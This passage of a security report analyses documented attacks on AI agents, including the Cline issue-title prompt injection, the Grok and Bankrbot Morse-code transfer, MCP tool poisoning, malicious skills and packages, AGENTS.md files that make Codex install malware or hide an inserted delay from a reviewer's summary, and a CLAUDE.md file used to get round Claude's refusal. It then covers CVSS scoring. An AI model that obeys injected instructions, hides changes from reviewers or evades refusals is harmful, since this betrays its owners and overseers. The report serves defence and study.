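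The agent's permissions, the hostile issue and the unauthorised release are documented, but it is an inference that the agent obeyed the issue and that the attacker then stole the token through the cache. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but not a proven one, and Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with it. Neither these accounts nor Bargury's includes a log of the agent running the attacker's command.

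The inference is still strong because the attacker had prepared a malicious package and named it in the issue, and within days the job that held the credentials showed signs of tampering. A thief could have reached the cache another way, such as by taking over a maintainer's account, but no one has reported evidence of that.

The attacker's motive is less clear. Bargury thinks they were a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The same account had just probed a New Relic test project that invited bug bounty hunters, and OpenClaw is harmless. SafeDep also thinks the release looks like a demonstration. But Cline hadn't agreed to a demonstration, and the same method could have delivered a program that steals passwords.

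The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. That is about the usual number. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* cites another company, Socket, which put the program's normal downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower than the number of downloads, since automated systems download packages too. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads did install it.

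According to the database, Cline reported finding no evidence of user-data exposure. Rizwan makes the stronger claim that nobody accessed any user data. That claim is well supported for the release itself, because SafeDep compared the files and found nothing new except the version number and the line that installs OpenClaw. For the weeks before the release, the claim depends on Cline's own audit of its releases, and Cline had already been wrong once about having revoked the token.

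### Grok and Bankrbot: a public reply as a payment order

Bankrbot is an automated service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions ordered in public posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok replies to people from its own X account, so it got a wallet too.

The wallet was also involved in an earlier incident, in March 2025. A user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token, Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot created it. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that Grok's replies led to 17 tokens in all. ForkLog put Grok's earnings from DRB at $270,000. Bankr, the company behind the bot, then made Bankrbot ignore Grok. Coinlive quotes Bankr's founder as telling an interviewer that Grok was not designed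 to "safeguard its funds".

That block would have prevented the theft in May 2026, but Bankr lost it when it rewrote its software. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the founder admitted this and explained that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

The attack began with a digital membership card for Bankr's club, an NFT (a unique token on a blockchain) that unlocked the wallet's full power to transfer money. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the card to Grok's wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* more cautiously reports that the attacker noticed a card that was already there. If BeInCrypto is right, a stranger could raise an agent's privileges by sending it an NFT.

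On 4 May the attacker posted a message to Grok, reportedly in Morse code. Grok decoded it and replied in plain English, tagging Bankrbot and asking it to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB to the attacker's address. The attacker sold the tokens almost at once and deleted their X account within minutes.

Grok had only translated text, which is normal work for a chatbot. Bankrbot made the serious mistake when it gave a stranger's words the authority of Grok's account because Grok had repeated them. If Bankrbot had followed David C's rule on privileges, Grok's reply could not have authorized spending more of Grok's money than the stranger could have authorized directly.

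#### The size of the loss

Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $200,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives $174,000 at the time of the transfer. These figures are all based on market prices for the tokens, so the attacker may have received a different amount for them.

The attacker returned about 80% of the money. The rest is worth between $30,000 and $40,000 on the estimates above. Bankr's founder said he would discuss that remainder with the token's community, and some reports describe it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group of DRB supporters calls it theft and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had identified them.

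#### Evidence for the transfer and the injection

The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and Bankr has confirmed that a prompt injection got Grok to order it. The wording of the attack is much less certain because the attacker deleted the original post and CryptoSlate could not examine it. The claim that the post used Morse code comes from other people's descriptions. Grok also described the event on X as a prompt injection, but a chatbot may be repeating what others have written.

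Even well-documented injections can be misclassified. QuillAudits (2026) lists a $170,000 loss at Bankr in May, apparently this one, among thefts through compromised private keys, although this attack did not require stealing a key.

### Both cases, link by link

| Link | Cline | Grok and Bankrbot |
|---|---|---|
| Payload reaches agent | Documented: the issue survives in an archive | Inferred: the post is deleted, others described it |
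| Model obeys | Inferred from Khan's tests and later signs of tampering | Documented by Bankr's statement |
| Tool can do harm | Agent's permissions documented, theft through the cache inferred | Transfer documented, origin of the membership card disputed |
| No check stops it | Documented: nobody had to approve the agent's commands, and the stolen token still worked | Documented: Bankr had lost its block on Grok |
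| Attacker gains | Release documented, no known profit, motive uncertain | Tokens taken and sold, attacker's right to the last 20% disputed |

### Seven candidates that fall short

Seven other events reported up to December 2026 resemble these two, but each lacks evidence of an outside attacker, of an injection that an agent obeyed, or of a real effect.

The closest to a confirmed case is a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes it as instructions for coding agents, disguised as engineering notes, to install malware and send out session tokens, which keep a user logged in. The company says it saw the attack happen and stopped it before it did meaningful damage. It also reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. It doesn't know how the file got there, but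 assumes that a browser downloaded it from a compromised site. Better evidence of what the customer's own agent did could confirm this case.

Three candidate cases lack evidence that a victim's agent obeyed the injected instructions. Zscaler's fake Python documentation took money only in Zscaler's own simulation. Alibaba Cloud sent its customers' agents a request for information, but nobody has shown that any agent complied. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools, which shows intent but not a successful attack.

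The other three cases do not qualify as confirmed exploitation by prompt injection. Researchers at Salt Labs staged an email attack on the agent Manus themselves. The creation of 17 crypto tokens in March 2025 involved no known attacker, and *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (OECD, 2025) classes it as a hazard because the OECD's monitor found no actual harm. The account behind the Cline issue did attack New Relic's test project, but it hid commands in the name of a code branch, and the attack used no language model.

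The seven failures and two successes can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the failures include experiments, accidents and attempts, and nobody knows how many real attempts have gone unreported.

### What the confirmed cases share

Both attackers used entry points open to anyone with an account, a GitHub issue and a post on X. In each case the software automatically passed their text to a model. Neither attacker had to get past a spam filter or hope that an agent would visit a particular page.

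The agents behind those entry points had much broader permissions than their tasks required. An agent that sorts bug reports has little need to run arbitrary commands, and Khan recommends limiting it to reading files and making a few necessary GitHub requests. Bankrbot would send a very large sum to an address chosen by a stranger. CryptoSlate suggests spending limits and a list of approved recipients, enforced by ordinary code outside the model.

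In both attacks, the most valuable permissions belonged to a second system, not to the agent that the attacker addressed. Cline's issue-sorting agent couldn't publish software, and Grok relied on Bankrbot to move the money. The second system trusted the first agent's output, which was cached files in Cline's case and a public reply in Grok's. An owner who checked only what the first agent could do directly would have underestimated the danger.

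No person had to approve the decisive step. Cline told Khan that its normal release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone who stole the token could bypass it and publish directly to npm. Bankrbot didn't ask anyone for approval, and with no administrator at xAI, it isn't obvious who could have given it.

Both attacks could also spread or make money quickly. A package registry delivers a new version to whoever installs the program next, and the DRB thief found a buyer for the tokens within minutes. By the time people reacted, the release had been available for hours and the tokens were gone. People later recovered most of the money by finding the attacker.

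Both companies also had prior warning. Cline had Khan's report for 39 days before he went public, and Bankr had identified the problem with Grok more than a year earlier. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the Cline flaw built on PromptPwnd, a misconfiguration pattern that another security company had already described. So neither attacker needed to discover a new kind of weakness.

The two cases may share some of these similarities because attacks like them are easier to notice. A rogue release in a public store and a transfer on a public blockchain are hard to hide. A theft from Ana's mailbox would leave no such public record, so the two cases are a poor guide to how common such data thefts are.

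### Simple wording against optimised attacks

In many research attacks, including GCG and Kurakin and colleagues' swarms, most of the effort goes into searching for a payload that works. The Cline attacker used a couple of ordinary sentences copied from a researcher's tests, and the order to Bankrbot was a plain request to send tokens. The attacker reportedly disguised that request in Morse code, which anyone can produce with a free website.

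The Cline payload used simple wording that presented the attacker's command as a step the agent had to complete before it could do its job. One of the payloads Nasr and colleagues used to defeat prompt sandwiching relied on the same idea, so an attacker can find effective wording without a long automated search, or copy it from someone else.

Khan's version worked every time on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did best in the Gray Swan competition. The two results are compatible because the attacks differed. Cline's software put the title inside the agent's instructions, which makes the attack closer to direct than to indirect injection, while the competition's payloads arrived in material the agent read during its work. Coding agents also install packages routinely, and Khan's attack didn't have to meet the competition's concealment rule. A model's good score against indirect injection is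 therefore weak evidence of how safe a product is if it pastes strangers' text into its prompt.

The later steps of the Cline attack were the ones that took technical skill. Poisoning the cache required a good understanding of GitHub's rules, though Khan's public tool had made it much easier. A benchmark that stops once the model runs the attacker's command would have missed the cache poisoning, without which the attacker would have got little more than the key to Cline's Claude account.

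Plainly worded injections don't work on every agent. When Salt Labs emailed Manus a hidden instruction, the agent flagged it to its owner as malicious. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers succeeded only after encoding a small program in JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus decoded the program, ran it and warned the owner afterwards. More elaborate payloads therefore help against better-defended agents, but an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can look for an agent that will obey a plain sentence.

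## Attacks through extensions, packages and ordinary software flaws

An attacker can also compromise an agent through the software around the model. The user may install a malicious add-on, or a package on the user's computer may contain hostile code. An attacker may break into an unpatched agent server, or copy prompts at a company that relays them to the model. None of these routes requires prompt injection, so a model's score on an injection benchmark is a poor guide to the risk they pose. The Cline release fits this category only partly, because the attack began with a prompt injection and ended with a tampered package.

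### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a separate program that provides tools to an agent, such as tools for sending email or searching a database. When the agent starts, its harness requests a list of tools from each server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs. The harness adds this list to the model's context. The model chooses a tool based on the descriptions, and the server runs it with whatever keys the user has supplied.

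An attacker can also put malicious instructions in a tool's description. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in a staged attack on the coding tool Cursor and named the method tool poisoning. It used a tool that adds two numbers, whose description contained instructions to read a private file first and pass the contents along in an extra field. The model reads every description, so a poisoned one can affect it even if it never calls that tool. The user may see only the tool's name, and the server can change the description after the user has approved it.

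A hostile server can also attack without a poisoned description, by doing something extra whenever the model calls it. In September 2025 the security company Koi found such a server, postmark-mcp. Its developer had copied the official software of the email service Postmark and published it under the same name on npm. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added a single line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

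The model worked correctly in this case. It called a tool to send an email, and the tool sent it. The copying happened inside the server, so the kind of log David C recommends, covering the model's input, output and tool calls, would have looked normal.

Paubox reports 1,643 downloads of the package across all versions, which, like Cline's downloads, isn't a count of victims. The malicious line of code is documented, and anyone who sent email through the version containing it almost certainly leaked that email. But there is no evidence of particular stolen emails, so the case falls just short of confirmed exploitation.

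Faulty MCP servers are far more common than known hostile ones. The security company Check Point found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 it examined, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish news report. Attackers may not have exploited these problems, so the 40% doesn't measure attacks.

### Skills and extensions

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that shows an agent how to do a particular job. Users of OpenClaw, the agent that the rogue Cline release installed, can get skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In February 2026, Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills there were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of them to one campaign, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Many of the malicious skills included instructions for the user to first install an extra program, which stole passwords.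 The deception therefore targeted people at least as much as models. These listings count as planted payloads, since a listing doesn't show that anyone installed the skill.

In July 2025 an intruder got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers add to their editor as an extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the project's build system had overly broad permissions. The intruder used the token to add the code to the extension's public repository, and an automated process included it in version 1.84.0.

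SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) describes the payload as a prompt meant to make an agent erase data. Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they submitted a proposed change on 13 July and received administrator credentials in return. The release followed on 17 July.

According to AWS, the code reached users but a syntax error stopped it from running, so it changed nothing on their systems. The payload had already passed through the release process, so it was the attacker's mistake that prevented damage. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installations covers the extension's whole history, so it doesn't show how many people received version 1.84.0. The attack on AWS's repository succeeded, but the attack on users' agents only delivered a payload that didn't run.

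Other extensions target the user's conversations with an AI rather than the agent. Birchtree's *Stealing your AI chats* discusses Koi's findings about browser extensions with 8 million users, including Urban VPN Proxy, which could collect conversations with ten major language models. The post argues that this is a traditional software problem, which seems right because an extension that can read web pages can read a bank statement as easily as a chat.

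### The Nx package compromise

On 26 August 2025, somebody published versions of Nx, a tool that JavaScript programmers use to build their projects, that stole passwords and keys. BeyondMachines explains that the attacker had first submitted a proposed change to the project with a specially written title. A flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub jobs, introduced five days earlier, let the attacker use that title to extract the token for publishing on npm. The entry point resembles Cline's, but here an ordinary script rather than a model mishandled the title.

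The attacker published eight malicious versions, which stayed available for just over five hours, according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity. Each version ran a script as soon as a programmer installed it. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that the script tried to steal login tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets and copy them to public GitHub repositories.

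The script also looked for AI coding tools on the victim's computer. According to the security company Snyk, the script tried Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q, started them with settings that switch off their safeguards, and had them search the disk for sensitive files. This was a direct prompt injection, with the script entering the prompt.

The fullest count of victims comes from a personal blog post, lf32's *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), which reports 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts, 7,200 exposed repositories and 2,349 verified stolen credentials. These figures measure harm much better than Nx's weekly downloads, which Gooding and colleagues put at 4.6 million, because most of those downloads happened outside the five-hour attack and many were of safe versions.

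The blog's subtitle overstates the assistants' role by attributing all 2,180 cases to the victims' "own AI assistants". The script already had the programmer's permissions when it called the assistants, and malware has long been able to search a disk without them. The totals also don't separate what the assistants found from what the script collected itself. The assistants did give the thief an already installed search tool that could take requests in plain English. Nx is a case of confirmed exploitation, but most of the theft could have happened on a computer without AI.

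### Packages that agents choose to install

Agents can also install a stranger's package on their own. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which helps AI systems read the site and may name software to install. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers checked 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and other big firms. On 120 of them, the llms.txt files referred to packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

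The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing but send a report when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent were among the tools that installed the packages.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary staged attack because the agents belonged to companies that had no part in the experiment, and an outsider's code got past those companies' real permissions and checks. The code was harmless, so the experiment didn't test what an attacker could gain. A human programmer could also have copied the outdated command from the same file, but might have noticed that the package was brand new.

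### The AGENTS.md malware

An AGENTS.md file contains standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to test a project. Codex reads the one in its working folder when it starts. Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The company published its account on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

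Part of this case was staged, but the file and what the customer's agent did with it were observed. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says that Forever's software stopped the agent as it tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package. If that account is accurate, a real payload reached a real agent that obeyed it and had the tools to do harm, and Forever's check then stopped the attack. The only source for all of this is Forever, which sells that check. Its guess that the file came from a website is plausible, because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click.

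The success rates come from the company's own tests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the malware, or more often a harmless stand-in, in more than 90% of attempts. The attack works only if the user has worked in the folder before, since Codex ignores these files in untrusted folders. The file's length and dullness matter because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command too.

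The theft of login tokens happened only in the staged part of the study. The researchers wrote their own file with instructions for Claude Code to send its traffic through a server they controlled, and it did so about half the time. The researchers could then use the captured token to take over the account.

Forever's data suggest that the necessary conditions are common. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. Those customers bought software for monitoring agents, so they may use agents more heavily than most companies.

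Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but not before opening a text file. That made sense when text files couldn't do anything. An agent that follows instructions in a text file removes the distinction between text files and programs. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents are working as designed.

In NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a security team built a malicious code library that wrote its own AGENTS.md instruction file when Codex set up a test project. The file told Codex to insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave the delay out of its summary for the human reviewer. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library.

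OpenAI is right that the attacker could already run code on the machine. But a malicious change to the owner's program can remain after the owner deletes the malicious library. The agent also wrote the summary that the reviewer would rely on. So the agent can make the damage longer-lasting and harder to see, even though it doesn't make the break-in easier.

### Flaws in agent software

Langflow and Flowise let people build agents by connecting components on a screen. Companies often run them on servers that also hold keys for models and databases. Langflow had a feature for checking whether code was valid, and attackers could make it run that code without logging in. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. The security company Trend Micro then described attackers using it to install botnet malware, which makes a victim's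 server carry out the attacker's commands.

The Flowise flaw was that its component for connecting to MCP servers ran part of a user's settings as code. The company VulnCheck reported in April 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. Both cases count as confirmed exploitation of agent software, though neither required attackers to influence a model. Botnet operators attack any server they can get into, but an agent server is a more rewarding target, mainly because of the keys it stores.

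Check Point found similar flaws in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. According to ETN, a settings file in a project could run an attacker's command as soon as Claude Code opened the project, without the programmer opening the file or approving anything. Another project file could start a hostile MCP server with no warning. These findings are not evidence that criminals used the flaws.

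The same report describes a criminal who used an instruction file on his own agent. Claude had refused to help him break into the systems of Mexican government agencies, so he put instructions for security testing into a CLAUDE.md file, and later sessions followed them automatically. This was jailbreaking, since the attacker was the agent's user, but it also shows how strongly such a file can influence an agent once it is in place.

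### Companies that relay prompts

An agent usually sends its model's input to another company's computers. The request may pass through a router (a service that offers many models through one account) and then through a hosting company or reseller, each of which can read the text. A malicious router can also alter the model's reply so that the agent runs a command the model did not generate.

VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes a test of 28 paid and 400 free routers, nine of which injected malicious code. The researchers also sent fake AWS keys, which look like logins for Amazon's cloud service. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that 17 of the free routers used those keys, and one router emptied a cryptocurrency wallet set up as bait.

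The team also ran deliberately insecure routers as decoys and saw 440 Codex sessions pass through them. In 401 of these (91%), the user had let the agent run tools without asking, so no approval prompt would have stopped an altered command. That share probably overstates how common this setting is, because people who use an unsecured router they found online are not typical users.

#### The Dragos canary study

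HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, ran a larger experiment from July to November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports putting canaries, which are fake secrets that no legitimate system would use, in two million prompts. The canaries included AWS keys and private web links. Each canary went to one provider in a single request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so if somebody later used one, Moore knew which request it had come from.

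The study found signs that outsiders had compromised at least three hosting providers. In the largest case, they stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They tested some of the keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. UA.News adds that the thieves looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and created new users so they could get back in. Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model because the provider had rejected them, so Moore thought the thieves were copying data where it first entered the provider's systems.

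The router company OpenRouter removed three providers in response. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. All three companies disclosed problems. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala reported an attacker on one of its servers, and Novita said it had mistakenly sent some customers' requests to the wrong company.

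The evidence is harder to interpret for Novita's requests, which went to the Chinese company MiniMax. Somebody opened the secret links in more than half of the requests sent to MiniMax's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or retention. According to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, MiniMax replied that a security system had saved links and opened some of them to check for threats. That could account for many of the visits, but it doesn't explain why one link turned up in a workplace chat weeks later, which MiniMax's statement did not address.

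The number of exposed providers is a minimum, because the study could detect a theft only if the thief used the secret. For the same reason, and because many prompts contained links instead of keys, dividing the stolen keys by two million prompts would not give a useful leak rate. Real thieves stole secrets planted as bait, and the experiment did not involve hijacking an agent. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, but nobody has counted those.

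The danger is greater for agents than for chatbots because an agent sends everything it reads to the model's provider. When Ana's assistant summarises her inbox, this includes her landlords' bank details. A thief at the provider could steal them without sending her an email.

### Recorded harm and what agents add

| Case | Grade of evidence | Best count | Would it work without an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
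| Poisoned tool description | Staged attack | None | No |
| postmark-mcp | Just short of confirmed | 1,643 downloads of all versions | Yes, in any program that sent mail through it |
| OpenClaw skills | Planted payloads | 341 listings | Partly, since people installed ordinary malware |
| Amazon Q extension | Planted payload | No known victims | No, though the intruder could have added ordinary malware |
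| Nx | Confirmed exploitation | 2,180 GitHub accounts | Mostly |
| Unregistered packages | Staged, but on strangers' agents | A few dozen reports | Partly, since people copy commands too |
| AGENTS.md | Observed, then blocked | One computer | No |
| Langflow and Flowise | Confirmed exploitation | No reliable total | Yes |
| Prompt theft (Dragos) | Confirmed theft of bait | At least three providers | Yes, but agents send more |

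According to the available counts, attacks through extensions, packages and ordinary software flaws have caused more harm than injection through content. In the Nx package attack, the attacker compromised 2,180 accounts and took thousands of working credentials. In the injection cases, the roughly 4,000 downloads of Cline contained a harmless program, and the thief who targeted Grok returned most of the money.

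But this lead depends almost entirely on the Nx malware, which put the stolen data in public repositories. That made its victims easy to count, unlike the victims of a mailbox theft. The counts are therefore better evidence of recorded harm than of total harm.

These incidents also don't show that agents caused most of the damage. Those involving Nx, Langflow and postmark-mcp would have been serious even on computers without a model. The remedies are familiar, such as limiting what a publishing token can do, installing patches promptly and checking new package versions before using them.

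Agents add two dangers to these old problems. They hold permissions all the time, so an attacker who gets control can use the owner's mailbox or command line without waiting for the owner to log in. They also act on text automatically, so an instruction file or an outdated line of documentation can control them much as a program would. Patching doesn't remove the second danger, because the agent is working as its maker intended. An owner can reduce it by running the agent in a folder that strangers can't write to and requiring approval before it installs anything.

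## Scoring the severity of an agent vulnerability

People use words like "high" and "critical" for both severity and risk, so the two are easy to confuse. Risk depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be. EchoLeak, for example, was severe, but Microsoft had fixed it before Aim publicly explained it, so by then the risk to Copilot customers was close to zero.

The best-known severity score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Scores run from 0 to 10, with medium starting at 4.0, high at 7.0 and critical at 9.0. Companies often patch the vulnerabilities with the highest scores first, even though CVSS measures severity rather than risk.

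### The questions behind a CVSS score

Microsoft scores its Copilot flaws with version 3.1 of CVSS. The scorer picks one of a few options for each of eight base metrics. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. The scope metric records whether the damage reaches beyond the component that contains the flaw. The other three rate the loss of confidentiality (private data leaks), integrity (somebody changes data) and availability (the system stops working) as none, low or high.

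The CVSS base score reflects how easy an attack would be, but not whether anyone is attempting one, and it is the same for every customer. CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, has threat and environmental metrics to correct for these limitations.

The threat metric records whether attackers are using the flaw, whether somebody has published a working demonstration, or neither. Leaving it blank gives the same score as recording that attackers are using the flaw, so filling it in can lower the score but never raise it.

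The customer fills in the environmental metrics, starting with how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter for the system. These ratings again default to the maximum. The customer can also replace any base answer with one that fits its own setup, which can raise or lower the score. For example, Ana could enter a smaller loss of confidentiality if she had already cut off her assistant's access to old mail.

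Version 4.0 also replaces scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. Version 3.1 calculates scores with an ordinary formula, but version 4.0 scores are hard to work out by hand. FIRST sorted the possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups and had experts rank them, and a calculator looks up the group and makes a small adjustment.

### Two Copilot leaks, worked by hand

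In March 2026 Microsoft published CVE-2026-24299, a flaw that let an outsider extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and scored it 5.3, which is medium. It had scored EchoLeak 9.3 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025), though it rated the loss of confidentiality as high in both filings.

The formula turns each answer into a number. These are the ones needed here.

| Metric | Possible values |
|---|---|
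| Attack over a network | 0.85 |
| Complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| No privileges needed | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The ease of attack, or exploitability, is 8.22 times the product of the first four values. To calculate the damage, or impact, the formula first combines the three losses into *L* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*). If the scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × *L*, and the score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to the next tenth.

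For CVE-2026-24299, Microsoft chose high complexity, required user interaction, unchanged scope and no loss except confidentiality:

- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.62
- Impact: *L* = 0.56, and 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Score: 1.62 + 3.60 = 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3

For EchoLeak, Microsoft chose low complexity, no user interaction, changed scope and a low loss of integrity. Changed scope brings in a different impact formula, 7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)^15, and multiplies the final sum by 1.08:

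- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Impact: *L* = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, which gives 4.72
- Score: 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

Changing one answer at a time shows where the gap of four points comes from.

| Answers | Score |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24299 as Microsoft filed it | 5.3 |
| Complexity changed from high to low | 6.5 |
| User interaction also changed from required to none | 7.5 |
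| Scope also changed from unchanged to changed | 8.6 |
| Integrity loss also changed from none to low, as in EchoLeak | 9.3 |

The size of each step depends somewhat on the order of the changes, but none of the gap comes from confidentiality. The 5.3 score therefore doesn't mean that less sensitive data was at stake.

Version 3.1 also has optional adjustments for whether working attack code and a fix exist. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists an adjusted score of 4.6. The formula takes off 9% because nobody has shown working attack code and another 5% because an official fix exists. A reduction of only 5% for a fix makes little sense for Copilot, which Microsoft fixes for everyone at once, though it makes some sense for software that many customers will be slow to update.

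### How much depends on judgement

Two of the intermediate scores in the table come from real filings. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, scored EchoLeak 7.5. According to GCVE, NVD's assessment differed from Microsoft's only on scope and integrity. Microsoft scored SearchLeak, the theft that began with a click on a Microsoft link, 6.5.

| Flaw | Complexity | User interaction | Scope | Integrity loss | Availability loss | Score |
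|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24299 | High | Required | Unchanged | None | None | 5.3 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Low | Required | Unchanged | None | None | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-24301 | Low | Required | Unchanged | High | High | 8.8 |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Low | None | Changed | Low | None | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24307 | Low | Required | Changed | High | None | 9.3 |

Every flaw in the table has the same answers for network access, privileges and confidentiality.

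EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out in much the same way, yet Microsoft rated the scope as changed for EchoLeak and unchanged for SearchLeak. If Microsoft had given SearchLeak the same scope and integrity ratings as EchoLeak, it would have scored 8.2. SearchLeak's need for a click therefore explains only 1.1 of the 2.8 points between their scores, and the rest comes from judgements that could reasonably have been different.

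EchoLeak's rating for user interaction is also debatable. Version 3.1 counts any action a user must take for the attack to work, and on a strict reading this includes asking Copilot the question that set off the theft. EchoLeak would then score 8.2 too and drop from critical to high. Version 4.0 handles such cases better because it has a middle option, passive interaction, for users who only do their normal work.

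The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* reports that NVD scored SearchLeak at 7.5, higher than Microsoft did. The formula gives 7.5 if user interaction is changed to "none", which would be an odd choice for an attack that needs a click.

CVE-2026-24301 is probably CoSnitch, since Microsoft published it on the day of the CoSnitch fix and credits a Varonis researcher among others. Its title mentions only information disclosure, but Microsoft also rated the losses of integrity and availability as high. Without those two losses, it would score 6.5, the same as SearchLeak. CoSnitch could change Copilot's permanent memory, which justifies rating some loss of integrity. It is less clear why Microsoft rated the loss of availability as high.

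A flaw can also score 9.3 when exploiting it requires user interaction, as shown by the partial record for CVE-2026-24307 at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. So a critical score doesn't imply a zero-click attack. To learn what an attacker would have to do, the reader needs the answers used to calculate the score.

### What CVSS handles badly in agents

An exploit for an ordinary software flaw usually works every time once the attacker has the conditions right, but an injection may work in one run and fail in the next. CVSS has only two options for attack complexity, so a scorer can't distinguish a payload that works half the time from one that works once in 200 tries. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had both success rates in the Gray Swan competition, with the higher rate for payloads that had already worked once.

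CVSS is also poorly suited to harm that depends on permissions. Suppose Ana and a neighbouring agency use the same assistant. Ana lets it search all her mail and send messages, while the neighbour lets it read only the newest email. The same hidden instruction could leak all of Ana's mail but do almost no harm to the neighbour. The vendor has to publish one base score for both, and normally scores a reasonably bad case.

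The environmental metrics let customers adjust the score to their own setup, but each customer would have to recalculate it, and again whenever somebody connects the agent to another account. A bank may have staff to do this, but Ana doesn't, so she will see either the vendor's score or no score at all.

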